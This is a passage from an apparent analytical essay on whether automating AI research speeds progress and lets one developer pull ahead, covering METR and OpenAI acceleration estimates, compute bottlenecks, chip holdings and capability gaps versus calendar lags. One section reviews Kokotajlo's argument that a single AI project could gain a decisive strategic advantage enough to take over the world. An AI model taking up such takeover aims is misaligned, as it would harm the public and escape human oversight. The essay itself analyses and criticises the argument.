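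If experimental compute grew as fast as labour, as Tadepalli expects, Cotra's estimate would fall back from 4–9x to 2–3x. That is close to Kwa's July estimate, although his covered only coding agents and earlier models. The published evidence is therefore compatible with Anthropic's researchers working either three or ten times as fast as they would without AI.

Anthropic's models may have begun improving faster because the company got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did, rather than because of agents. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist says that OpenAI's models drove that change and that Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace roughly doubled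 too. If agents had caused a second acceleration, one might expect the frontier to be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but it is not moving that fast.

METR accepts part of this, since it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The disagreement is about why the faster pace continued, and METR had seen unpublished evidence about that. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests that METR's graph could also show a one-time jump with the Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. Such a jump could come from training a larger model and needn't recur, so the lasting acceleration would be somewhat smaller than 1.9.

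### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI's figures suggest a much larger acceleration, but in a narrower measure, pretraining loss. This loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any later training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed using the measure to compare developers.

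*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyses the record of 13 models, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's codebase. It fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before that month and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. The Swedish outlet Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR later put the ratio at between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

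The ratio is so large partly because the earlier rate was so low. Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*) notes that GPT-5.2 had scarcely lower loss than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, but mostly through reasoning and other training after pretraining. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

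In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong writer, gw (2026), suggests an ordinary explanation for the 2026 change. In gw's view, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated human research all at once and put its unused compute to work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as the product of two years of research, which fits the timing of the change. gw offers this as the hypothesis that other explanations should have to beat, not as established fact.

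If agents had made OpenAI's research as a whole seven times faster, broader measures of capability should have accelerated at about the same time. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch index nor METR's own shows a matching acceleration. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, so benchmark scores can rise quickly while loss hardly moves. The measurements may also have a simpler problem. Mowshowitz mentions doubts about whether OpenAI corrected for a change in how its models divide text into units. He also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but thinks this unlikely.

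The sevenfold figure is thus good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, and poor evidence of how much its agents contributed.

### Shared speed-ups and differences between developers

All these figures compare a developer with its own past. If Anthropic and OpenAI have the same multiplier, it only raises their common pace. A lead grows with the difference between their multipliers. If one has a multiplier of 1.7 and the other 1.4, the first gains about three and a half months of research a year, measured at the pace before the speedup.

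No published figure measures that difference. OpenAI reports agent running time, while Anthropic reports how much code its engineers merge. OpenAI also counts how often people had to intervene in successful tasks of a given length, while Anthropic uses its own difficulty categories and definition of success. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's pretraining loss curve in December, and METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster this year, though less clearly than OpenAI's. But the companies measured loss on different test data, and a lower loss wouldn't show how much of the improvement came from agents.

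The estimate of Anthropic's acceleration in METR's study drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. These figures don't compare Anthropic's speedup with the industry's. METR suggests two possible explanations for the drop, both about scoring. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

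The closest evidence is nostalgebraist's comparison, in which Anthropic's public models have lately been improving faster than OpenAI's, although the data are sparse and noisy. But chips, staff or a new training method can cause such a difference, as well as agents. Nostalgebraist attributes Anthropic's acceleration to a method that put OpenAI ahead in 2024 and reached Anthropic about a year later. If this is right, the acceleration is an example of competitive smoothing, because the method spread to a rival and the rival caught up.

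Tadepalli attributes part of Anthropic's acceleration to compute, which rivals can also get by buying chips for experiments. Only the part that depends on an unreleased model can come from something rivals don't have.

Kwa reports that Anthropic's contributors merged 2.5 times as much code as before AI in late 2025, and eight times as much in the second quarter of 2026, after Mythos Preview arrived. Taking the square roots of these figures and applying Greenblatt's weights gives research multipliers of about 1.3 and 1.8. If a rival had stayed at 1.3 during the six weeks when only Anthropic had Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have gained roughly three weeks of research at the pre-AI pace. Over a full year, the same difference would be worth about six months.

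The six weeks are a minimum, so the real gain could have been larger, but it could also have been smaller because rivals were improving their own models in the meantime.

Measuring the difference would take a study like METR's at two companies, over the same months and with the same benchmarks. Even then, METR's current method might be too imprecise. If it estimated a speedup of 1.9 times for both companies, with the same confidence interval, the true speedup could be 1.5 times at one and 2.5 times at the other, and the faster company would be gaining a year of research on the other every year.

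Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Comparing developers would require a rival to do the same, and both would have to accept that the results could reveal their research progress to competitors. Pachocki acknowledged that risk when he published OpenAI's losses, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's evidence.

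## Whether the speed-up compounds, and how far compute limits it

A developer that uses agents to improve its models soon has better agents. If the agents also find a way to run on half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many. Each round of research can therefore start with a larger and more capable workforce than the last, and the research multiplier may keep growing even if the developer hires nobody and buys no more chips.

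Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this loop on a fixed stock of hardware. A software intelligence explosion, in their terms, is progress that keeps accelerating through better software alone. Software matters most in the short run because a developer can put a better model to work almost at once, while new chips and data centres take years, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

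The automated workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues, who include Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, estimate that OpenAI's inference chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of tests, agents used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, the chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. Frontier developers now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would use none of its inference chips to serve customers.

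### What r measures

Researchers usually find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. The loop speeds up if the automated workforce grows faster than the work gets harder. The two are compared using the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software quality eventually doubles when research effort doubles. If quality quadruples, for example, r is 2. Software that reaches the same capability with a third of the training compute counts as three times as good.

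Suppose that AI does all the research and that doubling software quality doubles the effective workforce. Then

growth rate of software quality ∝ A^(λ − β), with r = λ/β,

where A is software quality, λ is how strongly the pace responds to more researchers, and β is how quickly improvements become harder to find. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes 4.5 months and β is 1.

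| Doubling of software quality | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Third | 6.8 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Fourth | 8.4 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Fifth | 10.3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| All five | about 36 | 22.5 | about 14 |

Progress can be fast even if r is below 1 and progress slows over time. With r at 0.7, software becomes 32 times as good in three years. If r starts above 1, it can't stay there forever, because software eventually reaches physical limits.

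### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, estimated r in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared its growth with how fast algorithms had become more efficient. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, include values at which progress would fade.

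Chan and colleagues averaged the results across the three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. They note that this assumes nothing else holds research back.

The 17-month estimate is less reliable than the estimate of r. A λ of 1.4 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. They hope that r, the ratio of λ to β, is about right even if neither number is. But the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ were 0.7 and β were 0.5, r would still be 1.4, but the tenfold speed-up would take about two and a half years.

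The data have other weaknesses. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, so they assumed the rate was constant. Chan and colleagues warn that compute grew rapidly in the same years, so some of the progress credited to software may have needed more compute, which would make the estimates of r too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make the estimates too low.

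Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, based on OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. The growth rates they list imply an r of about 0.95, so changing the method can move the estimate across the threshold.

### The loop before full automation

All these figures describe a company in which AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when the loop could sustain an acceleration while people still do part of the work. They multiply three quantities:

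1. r, the return to research effort.
2. The extra research effort that a developer gets from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. The number of points that the index gains when algorithms become more efficient.

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even with staff and compute held constant.

They take r to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points, so each point must add at least 1/6.5, or 15%, to research effort. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

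The current figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when agents gave engineers little or no measurable help. If agents now make staff four times as productive, as Anthropic's poll suggested, the gain is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high. The fourfold figure also covers only labour. Applying Greenblatt's weights for labour and compute would reduce the 9% to about 5%.

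The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, between the two figures for the current gain. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the latest points have probably added more than the earliest.

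METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before. This is consistent with the points above, because the 15% threshold is for an acceleration that would continue without more chips or people, and Anthropic's compute was growing.

An acceleration can also begin and then stall. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and agents are good at improving only one. Even if they reduced that process's compute use to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They expect agents to help most where a computer can check an improvement quickly, as with code that makes inference more efficient, and less with new model architectures, which take a lot of compute to test.

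### Whether researchers can stand in for chips

The estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 assume that automated researchers can replace every input to research. Agents can replace people, but their experiments still need chips. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share of research effort at about two thirds. If the Cobb-Douglas formula holds and the number of chips stays fixed, only the remaining third can grow, so they divide all their estimates of r by three. The central estimates then fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress fades after full automation. Only the very top of the interval for language models stays above 1.

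That correction assumes a particular degree of substitution between labour and chips. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one largely makes up for less of the other. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, as with land and water on a wheat farm. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes, below 1 for complements and exactly 1 in the Cobb-Douglas formula.

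The table shows how much faster research would go with more labour and the same chips, if labour and chips matter equally at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up with 900 times the labour | Speed-up with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 240 | No limit |
| 1 | 30 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.67 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through the case where the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips is 0.83. The two are then complements, but research could still become about 30 times as fast before the shortage of chips stopped it from speeding up further. If the elasticity were 0.5, a million automated researchers would do little more than double the pace.

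The 900 comes from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which interviewed five current and former researchers at leading AI companies. They were asked to imagine that 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced every employee, while compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. Their estimates of the resulting speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times, which corresponds to elasticities between 0.5 and just over 0.9 in the table. Most said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said their company already had experiments waiting for chips.

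The five people Forethought interviewed disagreed about how much more a very large workforce of AI agents could learn from the same chips. Agents could watch every experiment, stop failing ones early and catch the subtle bugs that ruin results. Some interviewees expected large gains from choosing experiments better, but one thought that people were already good at it and that noisy results limited how much better anyone could become. The interviews took place in March 2024, before the first reasoning models, and Forethought found the interviewees through its own professional contacts.

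Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from companies' behaviour. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to this by using far more compute per researcher, the two are probably substitutes. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek and estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make the two strong substitutes.

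They then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it allows, since a new idea may be testable only in an experiment close in size to the largest training runs of the day. Each such experiment has become more expensive, because training runs have grown faster than compute has become cheaper. With this measure, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. This elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

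If the elasticity is below 1, a software intelligence explosion requires improvements to become easier to find as software gets better. If they did, human researchers alone could produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion is possible.

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between their two results, and the data can't settle the question. They had only one figure for the ratio of research compute to training compute, from OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. Their data therefore assume that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run is constant. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 rests on better data, but adding the size of training runs to the analysis changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

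Eth and Davidson answer the bottleneck argument by saying that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so agents could create some of the capacity they need. This works only if experiments can stay the same size. If they have to grow with frontier models, the developer will use the same efficiency gain to train a more powerful model, and testing ideas for that model will take as many chips as before. A developer could stop making its training runs bigger and do all its research at a fixed scale, where experiments would need steadily less compute, but it would give up the gains from larger runs and might miss some discoveries. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of training on human feedback, which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2.

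### The SlowCorp thought experiment

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary companies that use the same total compute, 10 million H100-years. The H100 is an Nvidia chip often used as a unit of computing capacity.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
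| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Nobody above today's median | Like a frontier developer's | All world-class |

Greenblatt compares three imaginary AI developers. NormalCorp does a year of research at the usual human pace. SlowCorp has a year's compute but only a week to think about how to use it. AutomatedCorp has AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people, so they experience 50 years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. He argues that if losing so much labour slows research at least tenfold, gaining as much should speed it up at least tenfold, and his best guess for AutomatedCorp is 20 times. Anyone who expects automation to help only a little has to explain why adding labour would stop helping much at the amount developers happen to have today.

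One possible explanation is that companies have already balanced their spending on staff and chips. A farm with the right amount of water would lose most of its crop without it, but would gain little from 100 times as much. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much, because the compute used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years and remained useful. A critic who thinks progress depends on near-frontier experiments could reply that training runs grew along with compute, so researchers may never have had many more of these experiments than they do now.

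Another objection is that part of SlowCorp's disadvantage is irrelevant, because it comes from using methods designed for a very different ratio of chips to employees than its own 625,000 to one. It also couldn't finish an ordinary frontier training run within a week. An industry that had always had few researchers and plentiful chips would have built suitable tools, such as automatic searches over training settings. In that world, SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but perhaps not ten times slower, and the estimate for AutomatedCorp would fall too.

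The thought experiment is most useful as a check on consistency. It makes a large speed-up harder to dismiss, but the figure of 20 is still a guess, and Greenblatt says actual experiments could settle the matter better. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could run one by randomly varying how much labour and compute each team gets, though they note that this would be expensive.

### Who has the chips

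Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025, including what they used to serve customers.

| Developer | H100 equivalents (median estimate) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
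| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic and 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI. Gaps of this size can close quickly. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, and a rival growing at that rate would have gone from Anthropic's level to OpenAI's in a few months. OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and training in 2025. If Anthropic had used three quarters of its compute for the same purposes, it would have had slightly more research compute than OpenAI.

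OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent most of it from cloud companies, while Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies that own huge amounts. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, although they compete with its own AI developer. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI was using only 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five developers together probably used less than half, so any of them could take a larger share.

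The gap between American and Chinese developers is much larger. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). China has larger technology companies than those two, but American export controls restrict the supply of advanced chips to all of them. Domestic production can't yet make up the shortfall. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output of computing capacity at less than 4% of Nvidia's, and says the share could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Chinese companies can also smuggle chips or rent them abroad, which makes the gap between developers hard to measure.

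### From more chips to faster research

If r is above 1, progress accelerates, but one developer doesn't necessarily pull away from the others. Most of the available estimates of r come from the papers and progress of whole fields, so they don't describe a single developer.

A better private model can make one developer's research faster than another's, but the size of the gap depends on the compute bottleneck. Suppose two developers have equal numbers of chips, and the leader's model makes its research labour ten times as productive while the rival's makes it five times as productive. Under the assumptions in the table of elasticities, the leader's research goes 65% faster than its rival's if the elasticity is 2, 41% faster if it is 1, and only 9% faster if it is 0.5. A severe shortage of compute therefore supports competitive smoothing among developers with similar numbers of chips, because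 their private models then matter less.

Automating research worsens the position of a developer with a tenth of its rival's chips. As long as people do the research, a company with more chips still has to hire staff to make use of them. Once agents can do the work, the chips run the agents as well as the experiments, so more chips also mean more labour. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, a developer with ten times its rival's chips and the same human staff does research about 2.8 times as fast. If agents replaced the staff at both companies, the larger developer would also have ten times the labour, and its research would go ten times as fast as its rival's. For a developer with 1.5 times the chips, the speed advantage would grow from 1.2 times to 1.5 times.

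The calculation assumes that the extra agents don't duplicate one another's work, so it probably overstates the difference. But it doesn't require the richer developer to have a better model or a secret method. Chips count as a shared input under competitive smoothing because everyone can buy them, yet the developer with the most chips would have the most researchers.

The size of r affects how large such an advantage becomes. Suppose one developer has three times as many chips as another, both have fully automated their research, and neither learns anything from the other. With λ at 0.7 and β at 1, so that r is 0.7, the software of the developer with more chips would eventually be about 13 times as good as its rival's, and the ratio would stay there. With r at 1 or above, the ratio would keep growing. The assumption that neither learns from the other is unrealistic. Cunningham and colleagues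 mention that small differences in technical skill could open up large gaps in capability, but they don't model competing developers.

American developers with fewer chips than their rivals can try to close the gap by renting more, if they can raise the money. Chinese developers are less able to do this while export controls last. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI expects that companies with more compute will run more of the best AIs on their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same. In April 2026 it judged the gains from this "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years.

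## What it means to be ahead: capability gap and calendar lag

A developer's lead over its nearest rival can be measured as a gap in capability or as a lag in time. The capability gap can grow tenfold while the rival stays exactly six months behind, or stay almost the same while the lag shrinks from six months to three weeks. Whether competition keeps leads small therefore depends on which measure one uses. The choice matters more once research is automated, because the two measures diverge when the pace of progress changes.

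### Three measures of a lead

The capability gap is how much better the leader's systems are than a rival's at a given moment. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader's systems were at the rival's current level. Catch-up time is how long the rival needs to reach the leader's current level.

Suppose the leader's best model scores 120 on some index and the rival's best scores 110. The leader scored 110 a year ago, so the lag is 12 months. The rival is now gaining 20 points a year, so it needs six months to reach 120. The same two models are therefore 10 points apart, with a lag of 12 months and a catch-up time of 6. The numbers are related:

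gap = calendar lag × leader's average pace during the lag

gap = catch-up time × rival's average pace while catching up

The lag equals the catch-up time only if the rival covers the distance as fast as the leader did.

Unlike the lag, which describes the past, catch-up time is a forecast that depends on the rival's future chips and researchers and on what the leader does in the meantime. A leader that keeps releasing products gives its rivals more to learn from than one that stops.

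The gap is the hardest of the three to measure because it needs a scale. Ten points near the top of an index may be worth much more, or much less, than ten points near the bottom. The gap can also be expressed in months of research at a fixed pace, which is useful in calculations but hard to observe. Measuring the calendar lag only requires judging when two models are equally good, which is probably one reason people usually quote leads in months.

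### Hoarded ideas and time ahead

An argument about AI and world domination went wrong by confusing the capability gap with the calendar lag. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's view that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Many people took this view to imply that no single project could get far ahead. Kokotajlo still saw at least a 30% chance that one AI project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to take over the world if it chose to.

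He began with military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought several great powers of the past 300 years could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. None ever got 30 years ahead of the others. But if progress became 10 to 100 times faster, he reasoned, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would give the same advantage as a 30-year lead had before, and technology projects often have leads of that length.

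He then used a toy model to show how a project could keep such a lead. Each project discovers innovations at its own rate and either publishes them or keeps them private. It can use its own private innovations and everybody's public ones. The project with the most private innovations can therefore use the most innovations overall, even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total. If having more innovations also helps a project discover new ones, the leader's advantage over the second-best project grows even faster. He used the model to answer the objection that a project could pull ahead only by out-innovating the rest of the world combined.

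Kokotajlo didn't expect leaks and spying to become 10 to 100 times faster, because companies would still be made up of people. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. He also thought that investors or a parent company could support a project for about five years while it sold little.

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdraws a key step of its author's earlier argument, which had treated a lead in hoarded ideas as if it were a lead in time. If everybody discovers ideas ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many private ideas to stay the same number of years ahead. The review compares two developers to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

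That comparison assumes both projects keep all their ideas private. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally and providing 90% of the leader's acceleration. The distance between the cars then grows only slightly, and the time between them shrinks sharply.

A numerical example shows how much this damages the original argument. Suppose a project is three years ahead and would need to be 30 years ahead to dominate the world. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the project needs a lead of only three years, as he had said, but the ideas that used to put it three years ahead now put it less than four months ahead. It still has a tenth of the lead it needs, so faster progress alone has brought it no closer to domination. It would need ten times as many private ideas to get there.

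In his review, Kokotajlo lists forces that might lengthen a lead, such as the leader's appeal to talented people and investors, but concludes that they would have to be very strong to keep it from shrinking. He still holds that a shorter lead is enough when progress is faster. He also suggests, without giving a calculation, that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one company a decisive advantage.

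In the comments, a reader asked whether the ability to dominate depends on how many ideas ahead a leader is rather than how far ahead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that there was probably a better model than his "janky" one. Another reader argued that hoarding gets easier if technology speeds up more than the social processes by which secrets leak. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help a leader but didn't know whether it would help enough.

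### Two developers on the same path

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a race that puts numbers on the car comparison. The race runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering (capability 0) to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field (capability 1). Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that a leader working at full speed gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months. The leader's compute doubles every six months, and its research is ten times as productive per unit of compute at the end as at the beginning, so the second half of the scale takes about three months.

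The table shows the leader's position on this path and that of an imaginary rival that follows the same path six months later. Negative numbers are levels below the starting point.

| Month | Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Gap | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 6 months |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6 months |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6 months |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 6 months |

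The gap grows twelvefold, while the lag and the catch-up time both stay at six months. At any given stage of progress, the two developers have equivalent tools, chips and secrets. But in month 18, the leader's AI outperforms every human scientist, while the rival's is less than a third of the way there.

How much the gap grows depends on how strongly progress accelerates. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another, and each takes 4.5 months to double the quality of its software for the first time. By the end of the leader's fifth doubling, its software is about eight times as good as its rival's if r, the returns to research effort, is 1.4, but only about 1.5 times as good if r is 0.7.

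This kind of gap also closes if the leader stops making progress. If the leader in the table could not get past 1, the rival would catch up in month 24.

### When most progress is shared

Suppose a leader is six months ahead when progress everywhere suddenly becomes ten times as fast. Measured in months of research at the old pace, the gap is 6, and the leader now advances by 10 each calendar month. If the proportions match those in the wind comparison, 9 of those 10 come from discoveries anyone can use and 1 comes from the leader's private work. The rival gets the same 9 and adds 0.9 from its own private work.

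After a year the leader has gained 120 months' worth of research and the rival 118.8, so the gap has grown from 6 to 7.2. But the leader now does 7.2 months' worth in about 22 days, so the lag has fallen from six months to three weeks.

Catch-up time falls before the lag does. On the day progress speeds up, the rival is still at a level the leader passed six months ago, but it now needs only 18 days to reach the leader's current level. The lag drops when the rival reaches that level. A forecast based on the existing lag would put the rival's arrival about five and a half months too late.

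The lag stays short only if the rival can match nearly all of the leader's progress. Suppose instead that 3 of the leader's 10 are private, and that the rival adds only 1 of its own to the 7 they share. The lag still falls to about three weeks at first. But after a year the gap reaches 30, and the lag is back up to three months and growing by about six days a month. This somewhat supports Kokotajlo's guess about a company that does 30% of the research, provided no rival does nearly as much in private.

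The shared part of progress also limits how much a developer gains from automating its own research. Suppose a company makes 30% of the progress it benefits from, and gets the rest from other companies, universities and open-source projects. If agents make its own research 15 times as fast and nobody else has them, its overall pace rises to

0.3 × 15 + 0.7 = 5.2 times the old pace,

about a third of the headline figure.

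But the same calculation shows how automation can reduce the role of shared discoveries. The company's own discoveries now account for 4.5 of the 5.2, or 87% of its progress, compared with 30% before. If it keeps them private, its rivals miss most of what drives its progress. If all the others get equally good agents at the same time, all progress is 15 times as fast and the company's share returns to 30%. Developers therefore benefit about equally from research progress only if they automate at about the same time.

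### When one developer gets the tools first

Suppose two equally capable developers have the same chips and rely entirely on their own research. One gets agents that multiply its pace by m, and the other gets equally good agents D months later.

By then the leader has done mD months' worth of research at the old pace and the rival has done D, so the gap is D(m − 1). The leader was at the rival's present level D/m months after it got the agents, so

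calendar lag = D − D/m = D(m − 1)/m.

Once the rival has also automated its research, both developers move at the same pace, and neither the gap nor the lag changes. If the rival automates six months after the leader, and automation triples the pace of research, the leader does 18 months' worth of research at the old pace in those six months while the rival does 6. The gap is then 12 months' worth of research at the old pace. At the new pace that takes four months, so the lag is four months.

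| Multiplier | Gap after a six-month delay (months of research at the old pace) | Calendar lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 12 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 54 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 594 | 5.9 |

The capability gap has no upper limit, but the calendar lag never exceeds the delay, D. This is still true if the agents keep improving, as long as the rival gets each improvement within D months of the leader. The rival is then always slightly ahead of where the leader was D months earlier, because of the research it did while waiting. A company that keeps each new model to itself for six months therefore doesn't add six months to its rival's lag each time.

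The formula for the lead that a private model adds gives a capability gap. Dividing that gap by the leader's multiplier gives the calendar lag after the rival has caught up in tools. For example, Anthropic may have gained three weeks of research from its early use of Claude Mythos Preview. At its estimated multiplier of 1.8, that is a lag of about 12 days.

The lag outgrows the delay only if the rival's multiplier stays lower than the leader's. Suppose that after six months the rival gets agents that double its pace, while the leader's agents still triple the leader's pace. The lag is four months when the rival gets its agents, and it then grows by a third of a month every month, reaching six months half a year later and ten months a year after that. More chips or better experiment logs could produce such a lasting difference, but a release delay alone can't.

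*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes a similar delay in a model of competing AI firms. A firm's internal capabilities become visible to its rival, and start to earn profits, only after a deployment lag. A longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes it more tempting to break an agreement to go slowly. The delay matters in that model because the rival doesn't know it has fallen behind, whereas in the calculation above it matters because the rival lacks the tools to keep up.

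### A follower that learns from the leader

Most rivals neither share everything with the leader nor work entirely alone. They do some research themselves and learn the rest from whoever is ahead. Gan's model, which is about a leading and a following country, combines the two:

follower's pace = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, by whatever route. The follower has more to learn when the gap is wider, and it gets nothing from diffusion if it overtakes the leader. In the full model, the follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows and its AI improves.

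The simplest case is one in which the leader halts and the follower's own research adds a constant amount, a, each month. The gap, G, then shrinks by a + δG a month, quickly at first and more slowly as the follower runs out of things to copy. It reaches zero after

catch-up time = ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ,

where G₀ is the gap when the leader halts and ln is the natural logarithm. If the follower was keeping pace with the leader before the halt, its lag was G₀/(a + δG₀). Whenever there is any diffusion, this is shorter than the catch-up time.

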